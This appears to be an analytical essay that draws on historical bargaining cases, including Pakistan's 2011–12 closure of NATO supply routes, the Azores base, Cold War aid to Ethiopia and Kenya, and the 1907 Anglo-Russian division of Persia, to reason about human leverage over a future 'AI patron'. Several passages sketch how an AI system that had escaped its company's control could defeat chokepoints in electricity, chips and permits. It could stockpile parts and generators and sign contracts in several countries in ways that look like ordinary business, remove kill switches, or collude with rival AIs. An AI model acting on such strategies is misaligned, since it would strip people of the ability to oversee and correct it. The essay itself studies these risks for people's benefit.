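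Afghan politicians were careful not to reveal how far they could be pushed, and Washington rarely knew. Ordinary people are less careful about revealing their limits to AI systems. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, employees told Claude what prices they wanted before it bargained for them. That did no harm while Claude was working for them, but an AI patron that had heard millions of such conversations would have a good idea of the least each person would accept.

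## Pakistan's closed supply route, 2011–2012: control of something the patron needs

Pakistan's leverage in the war was simpler than Kabul's, which came from jobs that only Afghans could do. Afghanistan has no coast, and the shortest road for American supplies ran from the Pakistani port of Karachi. That road was a chokepoint because the United States needed it and Pakistan could close it. American officials eventually disclosed what the closure was costing them, so we can estimate how much Pakistan could have charged to reopen the road.

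### Seven months without the road

On 26 November 2011, American aircraft attacked two Pakistani border posts and killed 24 soldiers. Washington expressed regret and blamed poor coordination on both sides, but insisted that the Pakistanis had fired first, which Pakistan denied. Pakistan closed the two border crossings that NATO's convoys used and kept them closed for more than seven months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan*, a report on American aid.

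The Americans already had other routes into Afghanistan. In 2009 about 90 percent of their non-military supplies for the country passed through Karachi, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Central Asia and the Transition in Afghanistan* (2011). By late 2011 only 29 percent of all cargo went through Pakistan, while 31 percent went by air and 40 percent used the Northern Distribution Network, a set of road, rail and sea routes from the Baltic and the Black Sea through Central Asia. Two earlier, brief closures by Pakistan had prompted the Pentagon to start moving traffic north, according to the Associated Press' *APNewsBreak*.

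After November the Americans sent the remaining supplies by the northern routes and by air. According to Pentagon figures from January 2012, this cost $104 million a month, $87 million more than the $17 million it cost through Pakistan. In June Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, told senators that the closure was costing about $100 million a month. It was unclear whether he meant the total or the increase, but a defence official told reporters that he meant the increase, according to ABC News' *Afghanistan War* (2012). The closure therefore added between $87 million and $100 million a month, less than 2 percent of the war's $6 billion monthly cost.

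### How much Pakistan could charge

The next-best route limits what the owner of a road can charge. If the detour costs $100 million a month more than the road, a patron that cares only about money will pay up to that much extra to use the road, and will take the detour if the owner asks for more. The limit per truck depends on traffic. About 5,000 trucks a month used the road before the closure, according to Brookings' *Stuck in the Mud*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan's price* reports that officials expected up to 600 a day, or about 18,000 a month, once NATO began shipping equipment out as well as in.

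| Trucks per month | Most Washington would pay per truck, above the old charge | Monthly bill at $5,000 a truck | Monthly bill at $1,800 a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (before the closure) | $20,000 | $25 million | $9 million |
| 18,000 (forecast) | about $5,600 | $90 million | about $32 million |

The second row understates the limit, because sending 18,000 truckloads a month by the northern routes would have cost more than $100 million extra.

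Pakistan had been collecting about $250 a truck and reportedly asked for $5,000. At the old level of traffic, the $5,000 fee would have come to a quarter of what the detour was costing, and half of what Pakistan would have got from an even split of the savings. In May 2012 the two sides came close to agreeing on $1,500 to $1,800. But when the road reopened in July, Pakistan got no increase. In a statement carried in Dawn's *Press Statement*, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said Pakistan would continue to charge no transit fee, so the old $250 apparently counted as some other kind of charge.

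Pakistan settled for so little partly because Washington was also withholding money that Pakistan wanted. The United States reimbursed Pakistan for supporting American military operations, but had paid nothing since December 2010. When the road reopened, the administration announced that it would release $1.18 billion, which the Congressional Research Service calls an apparent quid pro quo. That money covered eleven months before the closure, at about $107 million a month. A later payment of $688 million covered the next six months, at about $115 million a month.

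Congress then barred reimbursement for the months when the road was closed. At the earlier rates, Pakistan lost roughly $750 million to $800 million, while the detour cost the United States $600 million to $700 million, so the United States may have lost no money by the closure. The comparison is rough, since Pakistan's support was worth something to the United States and Congress passed the ban only after the road had reopened.

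Pakistan did have one growing advantage. NATO planned to end its combat mission by the end of 2014 and had a vast amount of equipment to take home, but the northern network carried goods only into Afghanistan. Defence officials admitted privately that Pakistan's roads would matter more for getting out than for getting in. In June 2012, however, the Americans and their allies reached new terms with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan allowing traffic in both directions. Pakistan reopened its road the following month. The timing may be a coincidence, but the new terms had given Pakistan less reason to wait.

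The northern routes also had chokepoints. The Central Asian states had been charging around $1,250 a truck, five times Pakistan's old rate. About 70 percent of the northern cargo entered Afghanistan through a single crossing from Uzbekistan, which wanted a 50 percent surcharge on its rail link. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told The Moscow Times (2011) that "we can't be prisoners of one relationship". The northern routes gave Washington several partners, but some of the money went to Uzbekistan's government, whose police tortured detainees.

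### The apology

Pakistan also wanted Washington to apologise. An apology would have cost no money, and a patron that cared only about supplies would have offered one in the first week, but the Obama administration took seven months. The Christian Science Monitor's *US apology to Pakistan unlocks NATO supply line* describes a heated debate inside the administration over whether to apologise. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. welcomes reopening of Pakistan-to-Afghanistan supply route* (2012) notes that, with a presidential election four months away, an apology also exposed Obama to Republican attacks for saying sorry to a country where Osama bin Laden had hidden for years.

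Washington's reluctance to apologise probably cost it less than $700 million, the upper limit if an apology alone would have reopened the road in December. Panetta told senators in June that matters other than the apology were keeping the road closed, according to The Express Tribune's *Elements other than apology keeping GLOCs closed*. Pakistan's government had also dropped its demand for an apology in May, during negotiations over the fee, and the talks still failed.

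In July Pakistan instead gave up the higher fee and accepted Clinton's words. She told Pakistan's foreign minister, "We are sorry for the losses suffered by the Pakistani military." She also said in her statement that both sides were sorry for the losses both countries had suffered, which let each government describe the exchange in its own way.

Pride therefore made the United States reluctant to apologise and led Pakistan to value an apology more than a fee of perhaps $9 million a month. An AI patron that felt no pride could apologise at once and lose nothing by it. A client that cared a great deal about respect might then settle for an apology when it could have had money or a lasting guarantee.

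### The Azores base

Pakistan lost most of its hold over American supplies in about two years, while Portugal's hold over American aircraft weakened over half a century. The United States has used an air base at Lajes in the Azores, Portugal's mid-Atlantic islands, since the Second World War. The base was valuable because aircraft of the 1940s and 1950s could not easily fly from America to Europe or the Middle East without stopping.

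In 1961 John F. Kennedy's administration began publicly calling for self-determination in Portugal's African colonies, just as a war of independence was starting in Angola. The agreement on the American base in the Azores was due to expire at the end of 1962. Rusk (1962), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, called American interest in the Azores "the only lever" Portugal had for changing this policy, and expected Lisbon to use it. The leverage worked to some extent. According to CEI-Iscte, a research centre in Lisbon, the wish to keep the base always tempered Kennedy's African policy, and the Pentagon constantly stressed the base's importance.

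But the United States had already begun to rely less on the Azores base. In 1963 Kennedy asked his defence secretary what the United States would do if it lost the base. McNamara replied in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that monthly landings had fallen from 537 to 442, about 18 percent, because transport aircraft could fly further and more of the other planes could refuel in the air. He expected the decline to continue. He could send most of the traffic through Newfoundland and Scotland, but 20 contingency plans for wars in Africa and the Middle East still relied on the Azores.

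The Americans could replace some uses of the base more easily than others. Kissinger summarised a 1975 study for Gerald Ford in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The study treated the Azores as more of a convenience than a necessity for aircraft crossing the Atlantic, because other bases could do the job at some cost. It found no alternative that would let the patrol aircraft hunting Soviet submarines cover the same water. By then Portugal's leverage depended largely on the American need to track Soviet submarines, and it would weaken if the submarines went away.

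They largely did after the Cold War. In December 2012 the Pentagon announced plans to cut the workforce of about 1,100 at Lajes Field by at least half and return roughly 300 of the base's 400 buildings. *U.S. Reduces Staffing, Operations at Lajes Field* (Garamone 2012) quotes an official who attributed the decision purely to budgets. A patron usually has little reason to save money on something it can't do without.

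A chokepoint that has lost value can regain it. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Spain refused to let American aircraft use its bases for the bombing, but Portugal agreed to let them use its own, Reuters (2026) reported that March. By early April Portugal had authorised 76 landings at Lajes, its base in the Azores, according to Reuters' *Portugal says U.S. uses Azores base on condition no civilian infrastructure targeted* (2026). Portugal's foreign minister said the Americans had kept to the condition that they not target civilian infrastructure. Spain's refusal presumably made Lajes more valuable by removing one of its substitutes.

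### Chips, power and permits

AI systems need physical things that people control. The table lists five of these chokepoints and what an AI patron might do if the people who control them refused to cooperate.

| Chokepoint | Who holds it | How soon a refusal would hurt | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | A few companies, mostly in East Asia, and their governments | Slowly, because installed chips keep working | New factories, which take years to build |
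| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | Within hours | Generators on site, then its own power stations |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and the countries that host them | At once | Data centres elsewhere |
| Maintenance | Technicians and their employers | Over weeks or months, as parts fail | Other workers, and eventually robots |
| Legal permission | Governments with authority over the company | Within days | A different country, or ignoring the law |

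The limit on Pakistan's fee applies here too. Suppose a data centre uses one gigawatt all year, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours. The grid charges $60 per megawatt-hour, and on-site generators could supply the same power for $100. The grid's owner can then raise the price by at most $40 per megawatt-hour, or about $350 million a year, a little under $1 million a day.

That limit applies only if the generators are already there. If they took two years to arrive and the data centre's computing were worth $10 billion a year, cutting the power would cost its owner about $27 million a day. Under these invented but plausible numbers, buying the generators in advance would reduce the grid's leverage by more than 95 percent, even if the data centre never switched them on. The Americans got the same kind of benefit from opening the northern routes in 2009.

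Refusing to supply chips would work more slowly than cutting off electricity. If a fifth of an AI patron's remaining chips failed each year and it could not buy more, it would still have 64 percent of them after two years. The refusal could slow its growth, but it could keep running while it looked for another supplier. Control of electricity would therefore be more useful to a country with an urgent demand, and control of chips to one that wanted to keep an AI system from becoming much more powerful.

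### The June 2026 order

A government has already made a company withdraw AI models by requiring legal permission for their use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Bloomberg Government, *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut off access for everyone (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

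The department relied on export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. Lawfare, a national security law website, called this the first use of such controls to control access to an AI model. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

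The order lasted less than three weeks, but its effects lasted longer. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the order turned a nominally voluntary system for reviewing new models into a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request.

This leverage belonged to the Commerce Department. Anthropic's customers had none, and many of them lost a product they were paying for. The public did not decide how the department used its power either. Just Security, another legal website, found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the order was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. At the other chokepoints, too, the public would not decide how the leverage was used. If Taiwan's chip factories gave people leverage over an AI patron,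 the factories' owners and Taiwan's government would decide what to ask for, and they might well ask for something that helped only Taiwan.

Using a chokepoint also encourages the other side to find a way around it. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. They could choose a Chinese supplier, or download a model and run it on their own computers. Pakistan's short closures likewise encouraged the Pentagon to look for other routes.

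The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. It restricted who could use the models but did not require the company to stop running them. An AI system that had escaped its company's control would have no licence to lose, so a government would have to find the computers it was running on and cut them off. Control over legal permission therefore gives people strong leverage over companies but little over an AI patron, unless they also control something physical.

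### Rival suppliers and replacements

A chokepoint gives much less leverage when several suppliers compete. Suppose a shipment of chips is worth 100 to an AI patron and costs 10 to make. A single supplier could ask for almost 100. If two suppliers could each fill the whole order, either would gain by undercutting the other until the price was close to 10. To keep their leverage, they would have to agree to refuse together, and each would be tempted to break the agreement.

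The situation is different when the patron needs every supplier at once. A Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of those chips. The two companies don't compete with each other, so either could stop production of those chips alone. The northern supply network worked partly this way, since a truck that had crossed Kazakhstan still needed permission from Uzbekistan. An AI patron would have to satisfy or replace every company in such a chain, which gives people more protection than any one company does.

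Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, proposes that countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands' European neighbours use this kind of leverage on the United States. They would supply chips in return for access to American AI, and would have to be willing to sell to China if Washington refused. The proposal includes devices that would let allies disable American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. Forethought admits that parts of this are far from anything governments now discuss, and argues that countries will have less leverage the longer they wait.

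The proposal concerns bargaining between states, but a kill switch might also work on an AI patron, since it would worsen the patron's prospects without a deal. The people holding the switch would have to be willing to use it, and the patron would have to be unable to remove it or move its work elsewhere. Willingness may be harder to maintain, because using the switch could harm people other than its target. Pakistan's closure also stranded hundreds of trucks carrying goods for Afghan civilians. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the same data centres as the AI patron, cutting the electricity would hurt the people who cut it, perhaps more than it hurt the patron.

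An AI patron could also prepare earlier than the Pentagon, which moved much of its traffic north only after Pakistan had twice shown that it would close the road. The AI could store spare parts, buy generators and sign contracts in several countries before anyone refused it anything. Each purchase would look like ordinary business, so people would find out how little leverage their chokepoint gave them only when they tried to use it.

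## Africa after the Cold War: one rival patron leaves and another arrives

Pakistan lost leverage once the Pentagon had other routes, and a client can gain leverage in a similar way by finding another patron. From the late 1950s, African governments that disliked Western terms could ask the Soviet Union for loans and weapons. Moscow largely stopped competing for influence with these governments around 1989, and about ten years later China began to finance African governments on a large scale.

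Western donors changed much less than their rivals did, with the World Bank and the same few governments supplying most of the aid throughout. If African clients' leverage fell when the Soviet Union left and recovered when China arrived, that leverage was probably structural, meaning it depended on the presence of a rival patron.

### What a second bidder is worth

Suppose a patron wants a favour, such as a military base, that is worth 8 to the patron and costs the client 1 to grant. If the client has no other patron to turn to, a patron that can hold out needs to pay only 1 or slightly more.

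Now a second patron arrives that also values the favour at 8. If one patron offers 1, the other can offer 2 and still gain 6. The bidding can continue until an offer reaches 8, when neither patron would gain by offering more. The client's profit rises from almost nothing to as much as 7.

The price of a favour depends on how much the losing bidder wants it. A rival that values the favour at 5 will stop bidding at 5, so the other patron can get it for slightly more. If the rival leaves, the price falls back to 1. The client doesn't have to make a deal with the rival to get the higher price, as long as the rival's offer is real.

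### Ethiopia's Soviet credit

Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia had a communications station that Washington wanted. The station, Kagnew in the northern city of Asmara, relayed American messages across the Middle East, Africa and the Indian Ocean. Ethiopia had received $107 million in American aid over seven years, but its officials thought this too little and complained about having to account for the money, according to Time's *Ethiopia the plums of neutrality*. In 1959 the emperor toured Europe and the Soviet bloc and came home with a $100 million Soviet credit and smaller sums from Czechoslovakia, Germany and Yugoslavia.

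The United States responded the next year. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for African Affairs (Satterthwaite)* (Satterthwaite, 1960) told the secretary of state that the United States was about to increase military aid to Ethiopia in order to "limit Soviet penetration" and get more facilities. The agreement stayed secret until a Senate inquiry ten years later. *U.S. '60 Pact to Train Ethiopian Army Told* (Marder, 1970) reported that the United States had in effect outbid the Soviet Union to remain Ethiopia's main arms supplier. By then it had given Ethiopia $147 million in military aid since 1953, nearly half of all its military aid to Africa.

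Ethiopia had used almost none of its Soviet credit when Washington raised its offer. In March 1960 NATO officials noted that nobody had yet chosen the projects the credit would fund. The credit was only one reason for the American offer. The Americans wanted to enlarge Kagnew anyway, and neighbouring Somalia, which claimed a large part of Ethiopia, became independent that July.

Somalia tried to get Western arms too, with much less success. In 1962 Western countries offered it $10 million in security assistance, and it took a Soviet offer of $32 million instead. Western governments didn't match the Soviet offer because they didn't want to build up an army that might attack its neighbours.

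The emperor's position also protected him from demands for reform. Meisler's *Ethiopia* (1972) reports that Sweden threatened to end its aid unless parliament passed a land reform bill by that July. American officials admitted in private that they would never do the same, which Meisler attributed to the American base at Kagnew. An embassy official told him that the United States had "paid rent for the base" in military aid. Sweden had no base to lose and was not competing with Moscow for Ethiopia, so it risked less by making the threat.

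By the mid-1970s the United States was scaling down its Kagnew base. Washington still agreed to send Ethiopia more arms, partly because it feared Ethiopia would otherwise turn to "unfriendly powers", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–6, Documents on Africa*. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration cut off aid to the military government that had overthrown the emperor. Its leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, closed Kagnew that April and turned to the Soviet Union, as the Heritage Foundation's *War in the Horn of Africa* describes. Ethiopia had therefore been able to switch patrons, as Washington had feared.

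Somalia invaded Ethiopia the same year. When Moscow backed Ethiopia, Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers and sought support from Washington. The superpowers' competition had brought both governments good terms, but it had also armed both sides of the war.

### Kenya and Zaire after 1989

During the Cold War, a Western donor that cut off an African government risked handing it to Moscow. That risk largely disappeared around 1989. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, had been one of Washington's main African clients for over two decades. Once the Cold War ended, the United States lost patience with his resistance to democracy, and it and other Western countries cut his aid, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Bungle in the Jungle*.

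Kenya shows the change more precisely, because its president, Daniel arap Moi, kept revising his timetable for multiparty politics. In the autumn of 1991 he said it would come in five years, and soon afterwards he said two or three. On 26 November the donors, meeting in Paris, suspended $350 million in new aid until he curbed corruption and opened up the political system, as Brown (2001) recounts in *Authoritarian leaders and multiparty elections in Africa*. Within weeks Moi legalised opposition parties.

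The donors' governments had not changed much, with Republicans in the White House since 1981 and Conservatives governing Britain since 1979. But Moi was also facing protests at home, and the donors had new reasons to be selective. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Major Aid Donors Target Kenya For Violations of Human Rights*, an American aid official said that "the competition has increased for the pot of funds", because Eastern Europe and the newly independent Baltic states now wanted aid too. African governments that rival patrons had courted before 1989 now had to compete for patrons themselves.

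Moi still kept power. Human Rights Watch noted that his concession left the basic structure of authoritarian rule intact. He won the election of December 1992 with 37 percent of the vote, after fraud, bans on opposition rallies and attacks on ethnic groups that supported the opposition. Opposition parties called or threatened a boycott three times, and each time donors helped talk them out of it. Brown argues that the donors cared most about avoiding a breakdown of political and economic order. If so, Moi kept some leverage even without a rival patron, because the donors feared what might follow his fall.

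Moi had less success defying the donors on economic policy. In 1993, with aid still suspended, Kenya halted the reforms that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank wanted, and Moi called their policies "dictatorial and suicidal". A Western diplomat told The Independent that the donors, like a python, would keep squeezing. Kenya returned to the reforms within months, and the donors restored aid that November.

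### Aid and democracy before and after

Kenya might be unusual, so it helps to look at many countries. In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, Dunning (2004) reanalysed an earlier study of foreign aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Aid had a small positive effect on democracy over the whole period, but when Dunning separated the Cold War years from the later years, he found the effect only in the later years.

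His explanation is that the donors' threats to withhold aid had become credible. In the bidding example, a patron that cuts off its client while a rival is waiting loses a favour worth 8 and may hand it to the rival. Without a rival, the client will probably come back, so the patron risks much less.

The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Economic crisis and protest also pushed African governments towards elections in the early 1990s. Donors were announcing that their money would go first to countries that reformed, so aid may have followed democracy as well as encouraged it.

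The Soviet departure does not explain everything. The World Bank's average loan to an African country came with 6.5 conditions in 1980 and 36.5 in 1988, while the Soviet Union was still competing. A rival patron helps a client only with the things it can supply, and Moscow seldom offered the kind of loan that African governments in economic crisis needed. The Soviet alternative therefore did little to protect them from economic conditions.

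### Chinese money and World Bank conditions

China offered African governments large loans with few demands for reform, which the Soviet Union had mostly not done. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered help with reconstruction in return for freer markets and more openness about public money. Angola instead took a $2 billion Chinese loan backed by oil.

The Democratic Republic of Congo could not switch patrons so easily. In 2008 it was negotiating a Chinese deal worth $9.2 billion, about 90 percent of its annual output. But it also wanted Western donors and the World Bank to cancel its old debts, which China could not do, so Congo cut the deal to $3 billion to qualify for the debt relief.

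*Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2017) tested whether such cases are typical by counting the conditions on World Bank loans, using data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. It found that countries receiving Chinese aid got significantly fewer conditions. According to the abstract, they got 15 percent fewer for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid.

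That figure is almost certainly too high. In an earlier version of the paper, Hernandez (2015) gives a similar number, 16 percent, for an increase of one log point, which means multiplying Chinese aid by about 2.7. A 1 percent increase would have a much smaller effect.

Even the 16 percent figure is doubtful. The results table appears to give changes in the number of conditions, but Hernandez converts them as if they were proportional changes. The same conversion gives 219 percent more conditions for a rise in French aid, which is hard to believe. If the table does give changes in number, the Chinese result is about 0.15 fewer conditions per loan, or around 1 percent of the 10 to 20 conditions on a typical loan. For a country that already receives Chinese aid, even a tenfold increase would remove only about a third of one condition.

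The result is also fragile. It lost statistical significance when Hernandez tested Chinese aid alone with fewer control variables, though it held up when he included the Arab donors. He had expected richer countries to benefit most because they have more bargaining power, but he found the Chinese effect only in low-income countries.

*Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020) found no clear effect of Chinese aid on the number of loan conditions given to borrowers around the world between 2005 and 2018. Its best estimate is that a country with one standard deviation more Chinese aid than usual gets about 2 percent fewer conditions, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percent fewer to 1 percent more.

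They found that countries voting with the United States at the United Nations got fewer conditions from the World Bank. Their interviews turned up no case of a government bargaining for such treatment through Washington. They think Bank staff favour America's friends without being asked, either to please the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, or because they share much of its outlook.

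### Does the Bank believe the threat?

The amount of Chinese aid a country received last year is only a rough guide to whether it could replace the World Bank with China next year. In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean therefore tried to measure how believable the switch would be, using the number of Chinese projects in each country and how closely its UN votes matched China's.

She contrasts Pakistan, which voted much as China did and had 280 Chinese projects, with Argentina, which got its first in 2007 and had 67 by 2017. Pakistan could credibly tell the Bank that it had another source of money, but Argentina could not for much of the period.

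McLean found that countries with closer ties to China got fewer loan conditions overall, and the difference was especially clear for reforms that threaten a ruler's hold on power, such as open budgets and independent judges. When a country's votes moved one standard deviation further from China's, its loans came with 1.1 more conditions on public administration, a large difference given that loans with any such conditions averaged 2.1.

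The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Borrowers and years | Measure of the Chinese option | Conditions in the count | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez | Africa, 1980–2013, with Chinese aid from 2000 | Value of aid, estimated from media reports | Apparently all, including non-binding ones | Fewer conditions with more Chinese aid |
| Clark and Dolan | Worldwide, 2005–2018 | Value of aid | Binding ones only | No clear effect |
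| McLean | Worldwide, 2004–2017 | Number of projects and similarity of UN votes | Binding ones, with politically sensitive ones also counted separately | Fewer conditions, especially sensitive ones |

The Bank may have made more concessions in Africa, where China was a major lender, and a worldwide average would hide that. It may also have dropped non-binding conditions more readily than binding ones. There were fewer conditions to drop by the years that Clark and Dolan studied, and around 2012 the Bank decided to reduce the usual number of conditions on all loans from 10 or 11 to 7 or 8. Dollar figures for Chinese aid are also unreliable. McLean counted projects instead of adding up dollar amounts because about 38 percent of the projects had no recorded value.

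McLean's results are the most useful for judging whether credibility matters, but they have another possible explanation. A government that dislikes scrutiny may vote with China and also resist the Bank's reforms harder, even if the Bank doubts that China would lend it more. She controls for how democratic each country is, but that only partly rules out this explanation.

All three studies also count conditions only on loans that governments accepted. Angola, the best-known case of a government choosing China over the Bank, does not appear in Hernandez's data on conditions. The studies therefore point to a modest effect on the governments that kept borrowing, but there is little evidence about those that left.

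In the bidding example, the client's leverage depends on whether the patron believes it has another offer. Suppose the client says a rival has offered 5. If the patron matches that, it keeps 3 for certain. If it offers only 1, it keeps 7 if the client is bluffing and nothing if the rival offer is real. Offering 1 is therefore better unless the patron thinks there is more than a 57 percent chance that the client is telling the truth. A client the patron thinks is probably bluffing gets the same offer as a client with no alternative.

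### When both patrons pull back

China's financing for Africa fell from $36 billion in 2016 to $7 billion in 2021, according to Wanyeki's *The end of 'aid'*. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development and moved what remained into the State Department. The United States had been the world's largest donor, giving $63.3 billion in 2024. Trump said the country would no longer "blindly dole out money with no return to the American people".

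It is too early to measure how this has changed the terms African governments get, but the bidding example suggests most of these governments have lost leverage. If each patron now values the favour at 3, the bidding stops at 3. If one patron leaves altogether, the price falls to 1. A threat to turn to China means little to an American government that is leaving anyway, and even less now that China lends a fraction of what it used to. Some governments will face fewer Western conditions, but only because they have lost the money that came with those conditions.

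Governments with something that both the United States and China still want are in a better position. Chinese companies own most of the large cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United States wants more of that cobalt, and in December 2025 it signed a partnership with Congo that covers minerals. American cuts reduced food and cash for people in Kenya's refugee camps and displaced people in Nigeria, but the presence of these people gives the Kenyan and Nigerian governments nothing comparable to offer.

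Wanyeki, a Kenyan political scientist, sees the cuts as a chance for African governments to stop depending on donors. A government that could pay for its own clinics could refuse bad terms. But many of these governments are deep in debt, and Wanyeki thinks citizens who get so little from the state will not accept higher taxes.

### Bidding between AI patrons

Ethiopia got generous terms in 1960 because Washington and Moscow both wanted influence there, the emperor could have switched patrons, and American officials believed he might. The same conditions could arise with AI patrons. Two AI systems with different goals would have reason to outbid each other for something people controlled, such as a site with plenty of electricity. Each would make an offer for the site, and perhaps raise it to keep the other from getting the site.

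A weak state would also have to be able to switch patrons. Mengistu could close Kagnew because it stood on Ethiopian soil and Ethiopian soldiers could surround it. A country that let one AI patron run its power grid, banks and police could not credibly invite another in. It would do better to keep those systems under its own control and sell access for short periods.

People might find it easier to convince an AI patron that they have a rival offer than African governments found it to convince the World Bank. An AI system could probably check quickly whether the offer existed, so clients would gain leverage from real offers but little from bluffing. Clients could make checking easier by insisting on written offers that they were free to show to others. China often prefers its loan agreements to stay confidential, which makes it harder for a borrower to prove what it could get elsewhere.

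People would have no control over how long the competition between AI patrons lasted. Ethiopia did nothing to cause the Soviet collapse, and African borrowers did not decide how much China would lend. One patron could defeat the other, or lose interest in what people had to sell. The rivals could also reach an agreement, as Britain and Russia did over Persia in 1907.

A client state that expects its patrons to stop competing should ask for aid that will last after the competition ends. In 1960, the United States gave Haile Selassie mostly weapons and training, which needed a steady supply of American parts and money. But the same agreement also included help setting up a university in Addis Ababa, which is still open.

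## Persia in 1907 and competing AI agents in 2026: rivals who reach an agreement

Persia, as foreigners then called Iran, stayed independent through the nineteenth century largely because Russia and Britain would not let each other take it. In 1907 the two empires agreed to share it, and Persia lost most of its leverage without having changed anything. People who hoped to play rival AI systems off against each other would face the same danger. Andon Labs has run contests in 2026 in which AI systems manage competing vending machines, and these provide some evidence of how current systems treat rivals.

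### A country between two empires

Russia took most of the Caucasus from Persia in two wars that ended in 1813 and 1828. It could probably have taken more, but Britain wanted to keep Russian armies away from India. Persian governments used this rivalry by giving each empire something and appealing to one when the other asked for too much.

In 1872 Naser al-Din Shah granted Julius de Reuter, the British founder of the Reuters news agency, a monopoly over railways, mines and much else. Russia and many Persians objected, and the shah cancelled the grant the next year. In 1901 another British investor, William Knox D'Arcy, got the right to look for oil, but his grant left out the five northern provinces to avoid provoking Russia.

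Balancing also harmed Persia considerably, because each empire could block what the other offered. In 1890 Russia got the shah to promise that nobody would build railways in Persia for ten years. In 1914 the country still had only a few miles of track.

Rivalry also helped Persians who wanted to limit the shah's power. In the summer of 1906 at least 12,000 protesters camped in the grounds of the British legation in Tehran, where the shah's soldiers could not touch them. The shah agreed to a constitution and an elected parliament, the Majles, which soon refused a joint loan from Britain and Russia.

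### The convention of 1907

By then both empires had bigger worries. Japan had defeated Russia in 1905, and a revolution had shaken the tsar's government. Britain feared Germany and wanted Russia as a partner in Europe. On 31 August 1907 their diplomats signed a convention in St Petersburg that divided Persia into three zones. Russia got the north, including Tehran, Tabriz and Isfahan. Britain got a smaller, mostly desert area in the south-east, which guarded the approach to India. Each agreed not to seek concessions for railways, banks and the like in the other's zone, but both could seek them in the zone between.

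Britain and Russia opened their 1907 convention by promising to respect Persia's independence, but neither had consulted Persia. The Persian government learned the terms after the signing and refused to recognise them. Cecil Spring-Rice, the British minister in Tehran, wrote to assure the government that the agreement would protect the country.

Some British politicians, including Lord Curzon, a former viceroy of India, complained that Britain had given away too much. But part of what the government got in return was Russian help against Germany in Europe. This made the agreement hard for Persia to upset, since it had nothing as valuable to offer Britain.

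### The ultimatum of 1911

The Majles then looked for help from a country with no stake in the division. In 1911 it hired an American, Morgan Shuster, to reform its finances and gave him wide powers over taxation. Shuster set up his own armed tax police and tried to put a British officer, Major Stokes, in command. Russia objected because the force would operate in its zone, and Britain did not let Stokes take the job. That autumn Shuster's men seized the property of the deposed shah's brother, and Russian consular officials tried to stop them.

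On 29 November Russia gave Persia 48 hours to dismiss Shuster, promise not to hire foreigners without Russian and British consent, and pay for the troops that Russia was sending. Before 1907 Persia would have turned to Britain, but Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, now accepted that Shuster had to go. Grey had doubts about the payment, did not want Russian troops to occupy Tehran, and faced critics in Parliament who sympathised with Persia, but he would not risk the agreement with Russia.

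The Majles rejected the ultimatum. Russian troops moved towards Tehran, and on 24 December the Persian cabinet closed the Majles and accepted its terms. Russian forces in Tabriz hanged several supporters of the constitution. In March 1912 the Persian government promised to follow the principles of the convention it had refused to recognise, in return for a small joint loan.

### Rivalry returns

Britain and Russia still had little trust in each other in Persia after 1907. British officials complained as Russia tightened its hold on the north. In 1915, as wartime allies, they revised the bargain. Britain accepted Russia's claim to Constantinople, and Russia let Britain have the middle zone, where D'Arcy's company had found oil.

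After the revolution of 1917 the Bolsheviks renounced the tsar's claims in Persia, which left Britain as the only patron. In August 1919 Britain signed an agreement with Persia that would have put British advisers in charge of Persia's army and finances, in return for a loan of £2 million. Britain also secretly paid the prime minister and two of his colleagues £131,000. The Majles never approved the agreement.

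Soviet forces landed on Persia's Caspian coast in May 1920, and Britain, short of money, prepared to bring its troops home. Persia now had two rival neighbours again. Reza Khan, an officer of the Persian Cossack force, helped lead a coup in February 1921. Within days the new government dropped the British agreement and signed a treaty in which Soviet Russia cancelled Persia's debts to the tsar and gave up most Russian concessions. British troops left that spring and Soviet troops in the autumn.

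In 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union, once again allied against Germany, invaded Iran together. Persia's leverage seems to have been structural, depending more on relations between its two neighbours than on who governed the country.

### When a bargain between rivals lasts

No court could have punished Russia or Britain for breaking the 1907 convention. Rivals in that position keep an agreement only if each expects to lose more later from breaking it than it would gain now.

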